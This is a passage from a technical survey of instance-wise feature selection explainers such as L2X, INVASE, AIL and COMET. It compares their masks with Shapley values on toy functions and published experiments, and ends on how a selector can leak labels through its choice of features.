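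Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal removal is true to the model and conditional removal is true to the data, so neither rule is right in general. They compare the two on linear models, where the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its deviation from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$.

One of their models is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with normally distributed features that have mean zero. At (1, 1, 1), both rules give the scores (1, 2, 3) if the features are independent. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the marginal scores stay the same, but the conditional scores become (1, 2.4, 2.6), with some credit moving from $x_3$ to $x_2$, which has the smaller coefficient.

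Conditional removal can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. Marginal removal gave it a score of zero, while conditional removal gave it some of the credit. Crediting it is a mistake if the user wants to know what the model computes, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using other features as a stand-in for a sensitive one, such as ethnicity. They note that an auditor could also simply check the correlations.

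Two further experiments show when each rule is useful. In the first, the model predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. For each applicant, Chen, Janizek and colleagues ranked the features by their Shapley values under each rule and set up to ten of them to the mean, one after another. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its mean. The experiment also changes the model's inputs directly, so it doesn't test whether an applicant could change one feature without changing the others.

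The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a coefficient of zero. Conditional removal found more of the 40 genes than marginal removal, because it assigned importance to genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. Marginal removal did about as well when applied to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

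Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that marginal removal suits most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. When features are correlated, L2X explains neither the model nor the data well. It may keep a feature that the network doesn't use, so it doesn't reliably explain the model. When it can select only a few features, it also behaves like the Lasso and keeps one member of a correlated group, so a biologist using it to find genes could miss the others. Conditional Shapley values would at least give each member of the group a score.

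### Whether the mask depends on the network at all

The only information L2X gets about the explained network is its outputs on complete, real instances. If we replace the network that outputs $x_1$ with one that outputs $x_2$, every training target stays the same, so L2X learns the same masks even though the network now uses the other column. INVASE as published doesn't use even these outputs, since it trains on true labels.

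Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, call the general worry the sanity problem: a mask may depend only on the instance and have nothing to do with the network. Their method, AIL, makes two main changes to L2X. The selector receives the network's output as an extra input, and a second predictor, the adversary, tries to reproduce the output from the dropped features. The selector learns to help the first predictor and hinder the adversary, so the objective becomes

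$$\max_S \ I(X_S; Y) - I(X_{\bar S}; Y)$$

Training alternates between the two predictors and the selector. Liang and colleagues tested AIL on IMDB reviews, keeping ten words per review. The table shows how often the explained network made its original prediction when given only the kept words and when given only the dropped words. The second figure should be low if the kept words matter. VIBI is a variant of L2X with a term that limits how much information the mask carries. The last column shows the agreement between the network and 20 Tencent employees who judged reviews from the kept words.

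| Method | Kept words only | Dropped words only | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIL | 98.5% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| AIL, selector without the network's output | 92.5% | 54.3% | – |
| AIL, no adversary | 78.3% | 97.6% | – |
| VIBI | 90.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| L2X | 89.2% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| SHAP | 50.2% | 99.2% | 53.2% |

SHAP's 50.2% is about what random guessing would achieve with two classes, so a fault in the setup seems more likely than a failure of the method.

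The adversary accounts for most of AIL's advantage. Without it, a predictor trained on the kept words matched 99.3% of the network's original predictions, but the network, given the same words, reproduced only 78.3% of them. This gap is direct evidence that a trained predictor's success is a poor guide to how the explained network would respond.

The extra input is harder to defend. It raises the first figure from 92.5% to 98.5%, but a selector that is given the network's "positive" prediction can look for positive words. The network will probably predict "positive" again from those words alone, whether or not they were decisive in the full review.

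Neither change solves the copied-feature problem. If AIL keeps $x_1$, the adversary can reproduce the output from $x_2$, and vice versa, so the objective is zero either way. Knowing the output doesn't help, because the output equals both features. With a budget of two, AIL would keep both copies, so the explanation would at least include the one the network uses.

Liang and colleagues also applied the randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues had used for gradients. After they randomised the network's weights, the new masks had an average cosine similarity of 9.4% with the originals, which means that about one word in each ten-word mask stayed the same. When they randomised the data instead, the similarity was 10.3%.

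These results show that the selector doesn't ignore the network completely, but they are weak evidence that it finds the features the network uses. A randomised network gives different outputs, so any selector trained on those outputs, including L2X's, would probably choose different words. AIL's selector also takes the network's output as an input, so its masks could change even without retraining. Liang and colleagues give no such figures for L2X or VIBI. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that an explanation that stays the same when the network is randomised is probably generic. However, an explanation that changes isn't necessarily faithful. A more informative test would compare explanations of two networks that give the same outputs but use different features, and L2X is bound to fail it.

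Tests of this kind are rare for learned selectors. The closest later experiment removes the explained network from training instead of randomising it. In *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained VIBI on small photographs, once to imitate an image classifier and once to predict the true labels. They found no significant difference between the explanations. In one pair of runs with 64 of 256 patches kept, the predictor's accuracy was 82.8% when VIBI was trained on labels and 78.6% when it was trained to imitate the classifier. Other settings reversed the order, and some results changed greatly with the penalty weight.

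Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to stop imitating the classifier, since they want to extract useful features and retrain it on them. The same result is worrying for a user who wants an explanation of the classifier, but it is unsurprising, because a similar classifier was right on 96% of the CIFAR-10 images, so its outputs and the labels were nearly the same. The experiment compares accuracy, other summary measures and a few example images, but not the masks themselves, so the two selectors may still have kept different patches. A classifier that makes many mistakes would be a better test, because a selector trained on labels would have no way to explain those mistakes.

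### Selecting features by their effect

A selector can learn what the network uses if training includes the network's responses to altered inputs. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, try this for images. Instead of asking how well the kept patches predict the output, they ask how much the kept patches add once all the others are known:

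$$\max_S \ I(X_S; Y \mid X_{\bar S})$$

This amounts to finding the patches whose removal leaves the output most uncertain. The criterion comes from a measure of causal strength, calculated by cutting the connections from some inputs to the output and feeding in independent random values instead. Panda and colleagues show that the criterion equals this measure if patches don't influence one another, which is rarely true of neighbouring parts of a photograph.

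The assumption matters in the copied-feature example, where neither feature adds information once the other is known, so the criterion gives both zero. The original measure gives one bit to $x_1$ and zero to $x_2$, which is correct for a network that uses only $x_1$.

In practice, the method does better than its criterion. Panda and colleagues use no separate predictor. They estimate the output by running the explained network with zeros in place of the selected patches. At (1, 1), zeroing $x_1$ changes the output from 1 to 0 and zeroing $x_2$ changes nothing, so the selector learns to choose $x_1$. The method finds the right feature because it runs the network itself, though on an input that never occurs in the data.

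They compared the method with L2X on two classes from each of three image datasets. They measured post-hoc accuracy and what they call the average causal effect, which is the network's probability for the class when it receives the selected patches minus its probability when it receives the same number of random patches.

| Data and share of the image kept | Post-hoc accuracy, causal method | Post-hoc accuracy, L2X | Causal effect, causal method | Causal effect, L2X |
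|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 patches | 95.3% | 94.2% | 0.351 | 0.318 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 patches | 91.0% | 88.5% | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| CIFAR, 20% of pixels | 60% | 51% | 0.078 | −0.017 |
| CIFAR, 30% of pixels | 72% | 60% | 0.130 | 0.080 |

The causal method's gains on the two simpler datasets are small, and L2X was slightly more accurate on Fashion-MNIST with six patches. On CIFAR photographs of birds and trucks, L2X's patches did no better than random ones when it kept 20% of the pixels. But both measures replace the missing patches with zeros, as the causal method does in training, so the comparison favours it somewhat. Testing with a different replacement would show whether its advantage depends on using zeros.

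Graded explainers can learn from altered inputs in the same way. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) trains a network that gives each feature a weight for each class. A selector draws masks, the explained network classifies the masked instances, and the weights of the kept features have to add up to the same classification. In the example with the copied feature, the masked inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce different outputs, which shows that $x_1$ should get the weight.

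A mask can also be true to the model without any trained explainer. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score a whole subset by how far setting its values by hand moves the output's distribution towards the observed output $y$:

$$\mathcal{E}(S) = 1 - \frac{\log P(Y = y \mid do(X_S = x_S))}{\log P(Y = y)}$$

A subset scores 1 if it guarantees the output. In the copied-feature example, $\{x_1\}$ scores 1 and $\{x_2\}$ scores 0. Oesterle and colleagues prove that adding an irrelevant feature never changes the score. Their search tries single features first, then larger subsets, until one reaches a chosen threshold. It returns the smallest sufficient subsets, but the number of candidates grows so quickly that the search would be impractical for a long review.

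### Evidence that the network uses a feature

The most direct way to test whether the network being explained uses a feature is to change only that feature and run the network again. If the output changes, the network uses the feature. If it doesn't, the network may still use the feature when another one is missing. In the review with two adjectives, removing "good" has no effect while "nice" is present, so a full test must also change features in groups. Replacing features with values that keep the input realistic gives more convincing evidence than setting them to zero, and a result that holds under several removal rules is less likely to come from one strange input.

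Researchers can also test explainers on a network whose use of features they know. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, built such a test from a network that rates beer reviews in two stages. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone. An unselected word could still matter by affecting which other words the first stage selects. To rule this out, they reran the first stage on only the selected words and kept the reviews where it selected all of them again. They also required each review to have at least one clearly relevant word, meaning one whose removal changed the rating by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

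An explainer makes a serious error if it ranks a word that contributed nothing as the most important. The table shows how often this happened for networks that rate three aspects of a beer.

| Explainer | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| LIME | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| SHAP | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |

L2X did worse than SHAP on all three, although the test follows the keep-or-drop view of explanation. In one review, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous", but L2X left it out of its top 13 and ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first. A human judge could easily have accepted those words as a good explanation of a beer rating. Camburu and colleagues suspect that L2X's fixed budget is a major cause of its errors. L2X's training objective may be another, since words like "great" often accompany a high rating whether or not the network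 uses them.

The test covers only part of the network's behaviour. The two requirements kept only 12% to 23% of the reviews, depending on the aspect, and the network behaved most simply on these reviews. The check also removes all the unselected words at once, so it could miss two words whose effects on the selection cancel each other out.

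## What keep-or-drop loses, and what scores lose

When features are independent, an explainer can't credit a feature just for being correlated with one the network uses. Marginal and conditional removal then give the same result, and dropping a feature means averaging the output over its possible values. Even then, subsets and graded scores lead a reader to different conclusions, and a few functions simple enough to work out by hand show why.

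### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a network computes $f = 5x_1 + x_2 - 4x_3$, and each feature has a mean of zero. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 2. The table shows the average output for every subset an explainer could keep, and how far that average is from 2.

| Kept features | Average output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1$ | 5 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | −4 | 6 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 6 | 4 |
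| $x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | −3 | 5 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

Of the three features, $x_2$ alone best reproduces the output, although its contribution is the smallest in magnitude. Keeping only $x_1$ is worse than keeping nothing, because the −4 from $x_3$ is no longer there to cancel most of its 5. A reader who sees only $x_2$ highlighted can't tell that two much larger contributions were involved. The Shapley values (5, 1, −4) are the three terms of the sum, so they show the whole calculation.

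A different loss can change which feature is kept. L2X's theorem uses code length, which also depends on how uncertain the output remains. If the features are standard normal, the output has a variance of 42. Knowing $x_1$ lowers this to 17, while knowing $x_2$ lowers it only to 41, so keeping $x_1$ gives the shortest code. But the mask still leaves out $x_3$, which has a strong effect in the opposite direction.

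Camburu and colleagues give a text example in which two scores cancel out. Their rule-based model rates a beer by adding its scores for appearance, smell and taste. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1 for appearance and 0.6 for smell, subtracts 0.6 for taste, and returns 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" are a sufficient subset, but keeping only them hides the model's use of smell and taste.

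The Shapley values include all three aspects but don't make the cancellation clear either. "Good" gets +0.40 and "bad" gets −0.23, although their effects on the rating are equal and opposite. "Appearance" gets 0.12 and "taste" 0.03, although the model treats the aspects alike. A reader who has both explanations can learn from the scores that smell and taste had some influence, and from the subset that the rating would be the same without them.

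### Features that can replace each other

A mask can show that a feature is sufficient for the output without showing that it is necessary. Suppose a network outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and each feature is a fair coin toss. The average output is ¾. At (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the average to 1, so $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are both sufficient subsets. A selector limited to one feature shows only one of them. If it shows $x_1$, the reader may wrongly conclude that the output would have been different with $x_1 = 0$, when $x_2$ would have kept it at 1.

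Each feature's Shapley value is ⅛, because it adds ¼ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. These scores give the two features equal credit but don't show that one is enough. The function $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)$ has the same average, the same output at (1, 1) and the same scores, but its output falls to ¾ if either feature changes to 0.

It is unclear which kind of explanation people find more natural. According to Camburu and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee reported a user study in which participants divided money among three people who had jointly earned an amount equal to the highest score any of them achieved. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and every participant divided the money as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. A minimal sufficient subset would contain only the person who scored 5. But Camburu and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee don't give the number of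 participants or their instructions. Dividing money also invites people to think about fairness, which may not matter to someone asking why a network gave a certain output.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls sufficient subsets *pointwise* explanations because they concern one instance in isolation. It calls Shapley values *neighbourhood* explanations because they average over versions of the instance with features missing. That average can include model behaviour unrelated to the original output.

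Camburu and colleagues give an example where a sufficient subset of words explains a prediction better than Shapley values do. Their model rates only a beer's smell and assigns each opinion word to the nearest visible aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar", and the sufficient subset is "peculiar" and "smell". Yet "horrible" gets a Shapley value of −0.14, about the same as the −0.13 for "peculiar", and "Tastes" gets +0.26. This happens because Shapley values include cases where "Tastes" is missing, and the model can then assign "horrible" to the smell. Changing "horrible" to "amazing" moves the score of "peculiar" to −0.27, although the smell rating doesn't change.

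### Features that work only together

The exclusive-or function (XOR) returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. At the input (1, 0), knowing only one bit doesn't help predict the output. In the function $(x_1 + 1 - x_2)/2$, each bit contributes separately to the output. The table compares these functions with the two from the previous example.

| Function and instance | Average output, no feature kept | One kept | Both kept | Shapley values |
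|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ at (1, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 | (¼, ¼) |
| $(x_1 + 1 - x_2)/2$ at (1, 0) | ½ | ¾ | 1 | (¼, ¼) |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ at (1, 1) | ¾ | 1 | 1 | (⅛, ⅛) |
| $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) | ¾ | ⅞ | 1 | (⅛, ⅛) |

At (1, 0), the Shapley values can't distinguish XOR from the sum, but testing a smaller subset can. With one feature kept, the error is ¼ for the sum and ½ for XOR, which is no better than with none kept.

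The mask doesn't provide this information. With a budget of two, a selector returns both features for both functions. The functions differ in the errors for smaller subsets, which L2X and INVASE don't report. Listing the error along with the subset would tell the reader considerably more.

### What happens near the price

Suppose three features lower the log loss by 2.0, 0.11 and 0.09, and each gain is the same whichever other features the selector keeps. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ per feature, keeping a feature lowers the penalized loss only if its gain is more than 0.1. INVASE's ideal mask is therefore (1, 1, 0).

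The mask makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ look equally important, although the gain from $x_1$ is 18 times larger. It also keeps $x_2$ and drops $x_3$, although their gains differ by only 0.02. A penalty of 0.12 would remove $x_2$, and a penalty of 0.08 would bring in $x_3$. Graded scores would show that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both minor.

### Why selection probabilities aren't scores

The selector computes a probability for every feature before it produces a mask, so a user might hope to read these probabilities as graded scores. If $g_i$ is the gain from feature $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability, INVASE's expected cost is

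$$\text{cost} = \text{constant} - \sum_i p_i\,(g_i - \lambda)$$

The loss is linear in each feature's selection probability, so it is lowest when that probability is 0 or 1. If three features have gains of 2.0, 0.11 and 0.09, and the penalty for keeping each one is 0.1, the best probabilities are 1, 1 and 0. A fully trained selector therefore assigns the same probability to the feature with a gain of 0.11 as to the one with a gain of 2.0.

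Partly trained selectors produce probabilities between 0 and 1, but these depend on when training stops. Suppose all three probabilities start at ½ and their logits follow the average gradient in small steps. When the probability of $x_1$ reaches 0.99, those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ have moved only to 0.54 and 0.46. A value near ½ here means that the gain from keeping the feature is close to the penalty for keeping it, not that the feature has medium importance.

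Chen and colleagues call L2X's weights "importance scores", and these behave a little differently because L2X can draw the same feature more than once. With $k$ draws, feature $i$ appears at least once with probability $1 - (1 - p_i)^k$. The ideal weights maximise the sum of these probabilities multiplied by the gains. For the same three features, this gives:

| Selector | $x_1$ (gain 2.0) | $x_2$ (gain 0.11) | $x_3$ (gain 0.09) |
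|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L2X, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L2X, $k = 2$ | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0 |
| L2X, $k = 3$ | 0.800 | 0.145 | 0.055 |

L2X's weights rank these features correctly, but their sizes change with the budget $k$ even though the features' contributions stay the same. The weights spread out because the selector has to give minor features a chance of being drawn, so a sampler that avoided repeats would produce different weights. If two features are interchangeable, as in the OR example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5 when $k = 1$.

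An experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests that ranking by selection probabilities can also work badly in practice. Their explainer, AIM, has both a selector and graded weights. They picked ten words from each IMDB review and ran the explained network on those words alone. Its prediction matched the original for 99.6% of reviews when they ranked words by the graded weights, and for 80.2% when they ranked them by the selector's probabilities. AIM doesn't penalize its selector for each word it keeps, so a neutral word can probably get a high probability because keeping it does no harm.

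### Tracing a path of subsets

Training selectors with several different penalties per selected feature recovers some of the information that a single mask loses. In the example with three gains, $x_1$ enters the subset once the penalty falls below 2.0, $x_2$ below 0.11 and $x_3$ below 0.09. These thresholds equal the features' gains, so the sequence of subsets contains the graded importance information.

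The path can also distinguish functions with identical Shapley values. The next table reads each function's output as a probability of "yes" and measures the loss in bits. Its last column gives a pairwise interaction index, which measures how much two features contribute together beyond what each contributes alone:

$$I_{12} = u(\{1,2\}) - u(\{1\}) - u(\{2\}) + u(\varnothing)$$

| Function | Ideal subset as the price falls | $I_{12}$ |
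|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | Both features enter at 0.50 | ½ |
| $(x_1 + 1 - x_2)/2$ | One enters at 0.58, the other at 0.42 | 0 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | One enters at 0.42, the other never does | −¼ |
| $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)$ | One enters at 0.22, the other at 0.19 | 0 |

A path can still mislead when contributions cancel. For $5x_1 + x_2 - 4x_3$ with squared error as the loss, $x_2$ enters when the penalty per feature falls to 3, while $x_1$ and $x_3$ enter together at 0.5. A reader would think that $x_2$ matters most. Increasing the number of features kept gives a better hint, because the best subset changes from $\{x_2\}$ to $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and then to all three. When a feature drops out as that number grows, the features probably don't contribute independently to the fit.

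With real selectors, though, a feature may also drop out because each budget requires a new training run. Vo and colleagues trained L2X on IMDB with budgets of 5, 10 and 20 words. In a glowing review of a *Riverdance* show, L2X selected "amazing" with a budget of 5, dropped it at 10, and ranked it ninth at 20. The share of reviews on which the explained network kept its prediction hardly changed, at 83.4%, 84.8% and 84.1%. "Amazing" seems unlikely to cancel with anything in this review, so training noise or L2X's sampler is a more likely cause.

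Paths are also expensive. At the speed that Ellinson and colleagues measured for INVASE, five prices would take more than six hours.

Interaction indices fix graded scores more directly, by measuring how much the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. A positive index means that the features work together, as in XOR, and a negative one means that they can replace each other, as in OR. When there are more than two features, the index averages this difference over subsets of the others. The drawback is the number of results, since an average IMDB review has 26,565 pairs of words. Combinations of three or more features need separate indices.

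### Alternative subsets and groups of features

Showing several sufficient subsets would solve the problem with OR, since a reader who sees both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ knows that either is enough. L2X and INVASE return only one subset. SIS, which searches for sufficient input subsets, returns several, but they cannot share features.

Camburu and colleagues give an example where this restriction matters. Their model rates the taste in the review "Tastes good, refreshing" at 0.6, and it would give the same rating from only "Tastes" and "good" or only "Tastes" and "refreshing". SIS finds only one of these pairs because both contain "Tastes". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each of the other words. From these, a reader can tell that "good" and "refreshing" have equal influence, but not that the model needs only one of them.

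A longer list can also include false alternatives. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. But if an explainer removes "smell" and the first "amazing", the model assigns the remaining "amazing" to the taste. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" then look like a sufficient subset, although the model did not combine them in the full review. The Shapley values do distinguish between the two uses of "amazing", with 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

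Another option is to show interchangeable features as a group. *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses mutual information to define *representation redundancy*, which concerns the information features carry about each other, and *relevant redundancy*, which concerns the information they carry about the label. The groups can differ between instances. Grouping would help a biologist who wants to see every gene in a correlated set.

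Groups are less suited to the OR example. The two bits are independent, so neither helps predict the other, even though either one alone determines the output at (1, 1). In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Instance-wise Feature Grouping*, one reviewer pointed out that the method more or less averages the features in a group, so it works best when they are positively correlated. Genes whose expression changes in opposite directions may belong together biologically but fit poorly into such a group. The reviewer also saw no way to tell whether the groups found for smokers and non-smokers were meaningful.

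### Leaving nothing predictive behind

A selector can also find redundant features if training penalises it for leaving out useful ones. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, argue that this matters in medicine. One tumour may be enough for a network to predict cancer, but a doctor needs the explanation to show every tumour in the scan.

Their method, COMET, requires the kept pixels to be as informative about the label as the whole image, and the dropped pixels to be uninformative about it. The selector gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the mean pixel value fills in for whatever is missing. With $x_S$ for the kept part of the image and $x_{\bar S}$ for the dropped part, the selector minimises

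$$L_P(x_S) - a\,L_D(x_{\bar S}) + b\,\max(\text{share kept} - t,\ 0)$$

$L_P$ is the loss of a predictor that takes the kept part as input. $L_D$ is the loss of a *detector*, a classifier that predicts the label from the dropped part. The last term penalises the selector only if it keeps more than a share $t$ of the image. Zhang and colleagues set $t$ to 10%.

For OR at (1, 1), the criterion would require keeping both features, because a dropped feature would still fix the output on its own. For $5x_1 + x_2 - 4x_3$, it would require keeping all three, because any dropped feature would shift the expected output on its own. The selector could then no longer omit a feature because another one substitutes for it or cancels its effect. But OR would get the same mask as XOR, so the reader could not tell that one feature was enough for OR.

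AIL also applies a penalty when the dropped words can still predict the label, but it trains its adversary on those words. COMET's detector is trained on complete images beforehand and then stays fixed, so a poor selector can't cause it to fit noise. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes, the fixed detector raised the score for how well the map matched the object's outline from 71.4 to 76.4, compared with 60.7 for the best competing method. Without the penalty on dropped pixels, COMET's result fell sharply. COMET's classifier was right on 94.3% of the photographs, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary network of the same type.

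These results show that COMET finds whole objects, as its objective requires, but covering an object doesn't show which parts a network used. COMET also trains its own classifier instead of explaining an existing one.

The proof that the ideal selector meets both requirements assumes that the detector gives correct probabilities for partial images, although it was trained only on complete ones. If those probabilities are wrong, the selector can score better by misleading the detector. With nine equally likely classes, an uninformed detector has a loss of 3.2 bits, while one that gives the correct class a probability of 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits. The objective therefore rewards leftovers that point to the wrong class more than leftovers that reveal nothing.

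### Scores learned from a selector's masks

AIM combines both kinds of explanation. Its selector favours words relevant to the original prediction, and so determines which altered reviews the graded weights must fit.

The choice of masks makes a large difference. When Vo and colleagues removed the selector and drew masks at random, the top ten words preserved the explained network's prediction for 61.7% of IMDB reviews, compared with 99.6% for the full method. They argue that random masks rarely contain the combinations of words that matter in a long review.

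AIM also gives each class its own weights, which recover some of what a mask loses about which class a word supports. For a review that complained about a film but praised one actor's earlier roles, the top words for "negative" included "poor", "unfortunately" and "boring", while those for "positive" included "superb" and "great".

The same experiment raises doubts about the 99.6%. Vo and colleagues also tested whether the ten words chosen for a given class led the explained network to predict that class. They did for 98.1% of reviews with one class and 99.0% with the other. In nearly every review, ten words can produce a positive prediction and ten others a negative one. Preserving the original prediction is therefore weak evidence that the chosen words decided it.

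AIM's weights are also additive, so they have the usual difficulty with features that matter only in combination.

### When a ranking gives the smallest subset

For *neural additive models*, graded numbers lead directly to the smallest sufficient subset of features. These models add up the outputs of small networks that each see a single feature, so features can't interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) calls a subset sufficient if the predicted class stays the same however the other features change within a small distance of their current values.

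The algorithm calculates the most each feature could lower the score of the predicted class. It ranks the features by this amount and, starting with the smallest, drops as many as it can without risking a change of class. Suppose the score is 3.5 above the point where the class would change, and three features could lower it by at most 3, 2 and 1. Dropping the last two could lower the score by at most 3, which isn't enough to change the class, so the first feature is sufficient alone.

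Explainers for general networks often start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time. If such a method dropped the feature with a fall of 3 first, it would return the other two, because dropping either of them as well would bring the total fall to 5 or 4. That subset is *subset-minimal*, since removing either feature would make it insufficient, but it isn't the smallest sufficient subset.

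The worst-case falls are graded scores, but they measure something different from Shapley values. A feature can supply most of the current output and still have a fall of zero if small changes to it never lower that output. Bassan and colleagues calculate guaranteed bounds on each fall because testing a sample of values could miss a narrow dip.

Interactions between features make the smallest sufficient subset much harder to find. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) proves that the search can require exponentially many checks even if each interaction involves only a fixed, small number of features. The paper's exact method stays practical when the interactions form small, separate clusters, because it can treat each cluster as a unit.

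In networks with such clusters, the method found smaller subsets on average than two greedy searches on all nine data sets. On HELOC, a set of credit applications, it kept 21% of the features, while the greedy searches kept 55% and 62%. Each explanation on HELOC took about 12 minutes, compared with at least 50 for the greedy searches.

For overlapping interactions, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test that lets a shared feature take different values in different terms, so it can reject a subset that is in fact sufficient. In their example, changing $x_2$ lowers one term from 3 to −2 and raises another from −2 to 3, so the total is always 1. The stricter test misses this cancellation because it allows both terms to be −2 at once, and it rejects the subset. It gave smaller explanations than both greedy searches on only four of the nine data sets.

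The guarantee covers only small changes, up to 0.1 in these experiments, so an explanation can be very short. On breast cancer data, the average subset in the networks with separate clusters contained 1.6% of the features. The standard version of this data set has 30 features, so that is about half a feature per patient, and at least half of the explanations must have been empty. An empty subset means that no small change could alter the prediction, though the patient's measurements may still have affected it.

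### Networks that provide their own sufficient subsets

Instead of searching for a small subset afterwards, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to provide one with each prediction. The network has two outputs, a predicted class and a value $h_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, and it keeps the features with values of at least 0.5. It then runs again with the other features altered, and training minimises

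$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{same class}} + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The middle term is low when the second run predicts the same class as the first. As in INVASE, a higher $\lambda$ leads to a smaller subset. Refaeli and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up that applies self-explaining networks to business process monitoring.

The approach, called *sufficient subset training*, avoids a search that is NP-complete even when a fixed value replaces every dropped feature. It also trains the network on altered inputs, which may make the network respond to them less erratically. But it produces a new network that explains its own predictions, so it can't explain a model already in use. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet photographs and by less than one point on IMDB reviews.

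The minimum size of the subset depends heavily on what happens to the dropped features. Bassan and colleagues tested three rules for handling these features on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

| Dropped pixels | Share of pixels kept | Same class on second run |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 23.7%, or about 186 | 96.5% |
| Changed by up to 0.12, in the direction most likely to alter the class | 1.4%, or about 11 | 99.3% |
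| Replaced with random values | 0.65%, or about 5 | 99.1% |

The size of a subset means little without its removal rule, because a "sufficient reason" with 5 pixels and one with 186 guarantee different things. On IMDB the explanations weren't very concise. They contained 29% of the text (about 67 words of an average review) when a blank marker replaced the dropped words, and 50% (about 115 words) when random words did.

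Lowering the size penalty $\lambda$ also doesn't reliably enlarge the subset. As $\lambda$ approached zero, the subset for a digit settled at half the pixels instead of growing to include all of them. Bassan and colleagues think the values $h_i$ barely moved from their random starting points, and that an arbitrary half of the image was enough to recognise the digit. The network could therefore output a sufficient subset without having learned which pixels were important.

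The five-pixel explanations are suspicious for the opposite reason. No person could recognise a digit from five pixels surrounded by random ones, yet the network gives the same class 99% of the time. The network trains on its own selections, so it may have learned to choose pixels from which only it can identify the class.

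## How a selector can hide the answer in its choice of features

When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of features, and the predictor can learn to decode it while making little use of the features' values. This *encoding*, or *leakage*, is possible because the selector sees the whole instance.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example with two features. Each is a fair coin toss, and the label is their sum, $y = x_1 + x_2$.

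| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Label | What the predictor sees | What that value alone allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | $x_1 = 1$ | 1 or 2, equally likely |
| (0, 1) | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 or 2, equally likely |
| (1, 0) | 1 | $x_2 = 0$ | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| (0, 0) | 0 | nothing | 0, 1 or 2, with 1 most likely |

The selector keeps three of the eight feature values and drops the other 62.5%, yet a predictor trained with it is always right. In the first row, the predictor receives only $x_1 = 1$, so the label could be 1 or 2. But the selector keeps $x_1$ only when both features are 1, so the predictor can predict 2. In the second and third rows, the predictor predicts 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, because the selector keeps $x_2$ only when the label is 1. In the last row, the predictor receives nothing and predicts 0.

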